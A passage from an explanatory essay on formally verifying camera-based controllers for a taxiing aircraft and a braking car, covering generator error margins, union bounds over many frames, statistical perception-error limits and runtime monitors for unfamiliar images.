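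This brings back the Lp ball, now as a margin around the whole set of generated images, which makes the proof harder. Suppose the extra noise can shift the taxiing network's estimate of position by 0.5 metres. The steering rule multiplies position by 0.74, so the range of possible steering angles grows by 0.37 degrees at each end. Each cell can then have more successors, and the program may fail to prove some cells safe.

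The measured errors suggest that the margin would have to be large. On new frames, Akinwande and colleagues found a root mean square error of 0.041 for the small runway GAN and 0.118 for the colour braking model. The largest pixel error in an image is never smaller than its root mean square error. To cover all the braking frames at their recorded sun heights, $\delta$ would therefore have to be at least 0.118, nearly four times the 8/255 used in the CIFAR-10 problems. The taxiing and braking proofs include no such margin.

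Formulas for changes such as brightness could reduce the noise margin. If a generated frame is 0.1 too dark everywhere, a noise margin has to let every pixel vary independently by 0.1, while a brightness parameter covers the error with one number. The taxiing system already avoids this error because it shifts every frame to an average pixel value of 0.5 before the steering network receives it.

Yu's review *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models that can be formally analyzed, and points to research in which the simplified model's error is measurable. A proof could then account for that error.

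### From one frame to a whole journey

Suppose engineers prove the property with a margin, take 3,000 new frames at random from the intended conditions, and find that all of them lie within the margin. They can say with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.1 per cent of such frames fall outside the verified set. The taxiing and braking studies did not measure this rate.

A vehicle needs many frames in a row, however. If $A_i$ is the event that frame $i$ falls outside the set, the union bound says that

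$$P(A_1\text{ or }\dots\text{ or }A_N)\le P(A_1)+\dots+P(A_N).$$

If each frame has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling outside, the chance that at least one of $N$ frames does so is at most $0.001N$. The taxiing proof covers 16 seconds at one decision a second, so the bound is 1.6 per cent. The braking task lasts 11.9 seconds at 20 decisions a second, which makes 238 decisions and raises the bound to about 24 per cent.

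The union bound holds however the misses are related. The chance of at least one miss in the braking task would be 21 per cent if misses were independent, and 0.1 per cent if every drive had either no misses or only misses. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for a world model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. The system meets its specification over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is 78.8 per cent here. The formula requires the limit $\epsilon$ to hold at each step even after the model has been right at all the earlier ones. If 0.1 per cent is only each frame's overall chance of a miss, the union bound guarantees 76.2 per cent.

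These figures are upper limits on how often the proof stops applying, not on how often the car crashes. The network may handle an unfamiliar frame correctly, or recover on the next one. But if engineers want the proof to apply to 99 per cent of drives, the union bound requires a miss rate of about 0.004 per cent per frame. To support that rate with the same confidence, they would need about 71,000 independent frames without a miss. An hour of video contains that many frames, but neighbouring frames are so similar that they provide much less evidence than independent ones would.

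The generator may also fail to match camera frames more often when the network is driving than it did in the test. Akinwande and colleagues recorded their training drives with a controller that knew the car's true state. A car that relies on the network's estimates can brake too late and reach combinations of distance and speed that were rare in those drives, so the generator had fewer examples of such views to learn from.

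An average miss rate can hide this problem. Suppose 1 per cent of the test frames for a taxiing aircraft come from near the runway's edge, where 5 per cent of frames fall outside the set, compared with 0.05 per cent elsewhere. The average is still 0.1 per cent. But if an error takes the aircraft near the edge for four decisions, the union bound on the chance of a miss in those four alone is 20 per cent. Misses can also persist from one frame to the next, as TaxiNet's errors can.

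### Bounding the perception error

Engineers can avoid generated images by assuming limits on the perception network's error, for example that the estimated position is always within 0.5 metres of the truth and the estimated heading within 1 degree. A verifier then checks the controller for every error within these limits.

The taxiing controller shows how this works. With errors $e_p$ and $e_\theta$, the steering angle is

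$$\phi=-0.74\,(p+e_p)-0.44\,(\theta+e_\theta).$$

If the errors stay constant, the aircraft settles parallel to the centreline at $p=-e_p-0.59\,e_\theta$, where $\phi=0$. Under the limits above, that position is at most about 1.1 metres from the line. A full proof must also cover errors that change from one decision to the next.

Hsieh and colleagues (2022) apply formal models of perception to whole control systems in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. Akinwande and colleagues list this research among the alternatives to GANs and object that these alternatives either miss some of the variation in a camera's images or are too hard to verify in closed loop. A simple error bound is easy to verify but can allow errors that the network never makes.

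Recorded images can support the bound only statistically. Geng, Waite and colleagues use conformal prediction to set a separate error limit for each region of the state space, and such a limit holds with a stated probability. The method can also treat a whole drive, rather than a single frame, as one sample. Suppose engineers record 99 drives and note the largest error in each. If a new drive comes from the same conditions, there is at least a 99 per cent probability that none of its frames will have an error above the largest of those 99. Because this probability applies to the whole drive, the chance of exceeding the limit does not have to be multiplied by 238.

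However, a limit set by the largest error in 99 drives may be too wide for a proof. Scaling the errors by distance helps. If typical errors are 0.3 metres nearby and 2 metres far away, engineers can divide each error by the typical error at that distance and record the largest ratio in each drive. If the largest ratio across all drives is 1.5, the limits are 0.45 metres nearby and 3 metres far away.

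This method relies on trust in the recordings instead of a generator. The new drive must come from the same mix of roads and weather as the recorded drives and use the same network and controller. The error limit also doesn't show engineers the conditions that cause a failure, as a generator does.

### Detecting unfamiliar images while driving

Another remedy is to monitor for images outside the verified set during operation and switch to a safer action when one appears. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends such a monitor as a further layer of defence, with the system switching to a more cautious controller if observations deviate from the world model's predictions.

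If a detector catches 90 per cent of the frames that fall outside the set, the limit on undetected misses in the braking example falls from about 24 to 2.4 per cent per drive. But if it also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal frames, and these alarms are independent, 91 per cent of drives will have at least one. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent of drives, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.004 per cent of normal frames.

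Waiting for several suspicious frames reduces false alarms but increases stopping distance. At 15 metres per second, the simulated car needs about 15 metres to stop with full braking, and waiting for ten frames adds another 7.5 metres.

The reply to the critics also describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier checks only whether a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next few steps. For the braking car, the backup could be full braking, which needs no camera. But the check requires the distance to the obstacle, so a car with no other sensor would have to rely on the camera-based estimate, which is in doubt because the image is unfamiliar.

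The autoencoder condition of Xie and colleagues suits this purpose because a computer can test each new frame the same way the proof tested its inputs. With a generator, the computer has to search for the closest generated image without being given the vehicle's true position. The detector could therefore accept a frame that matches only an image generated for the wrong position, and the proof would not cover that frame.
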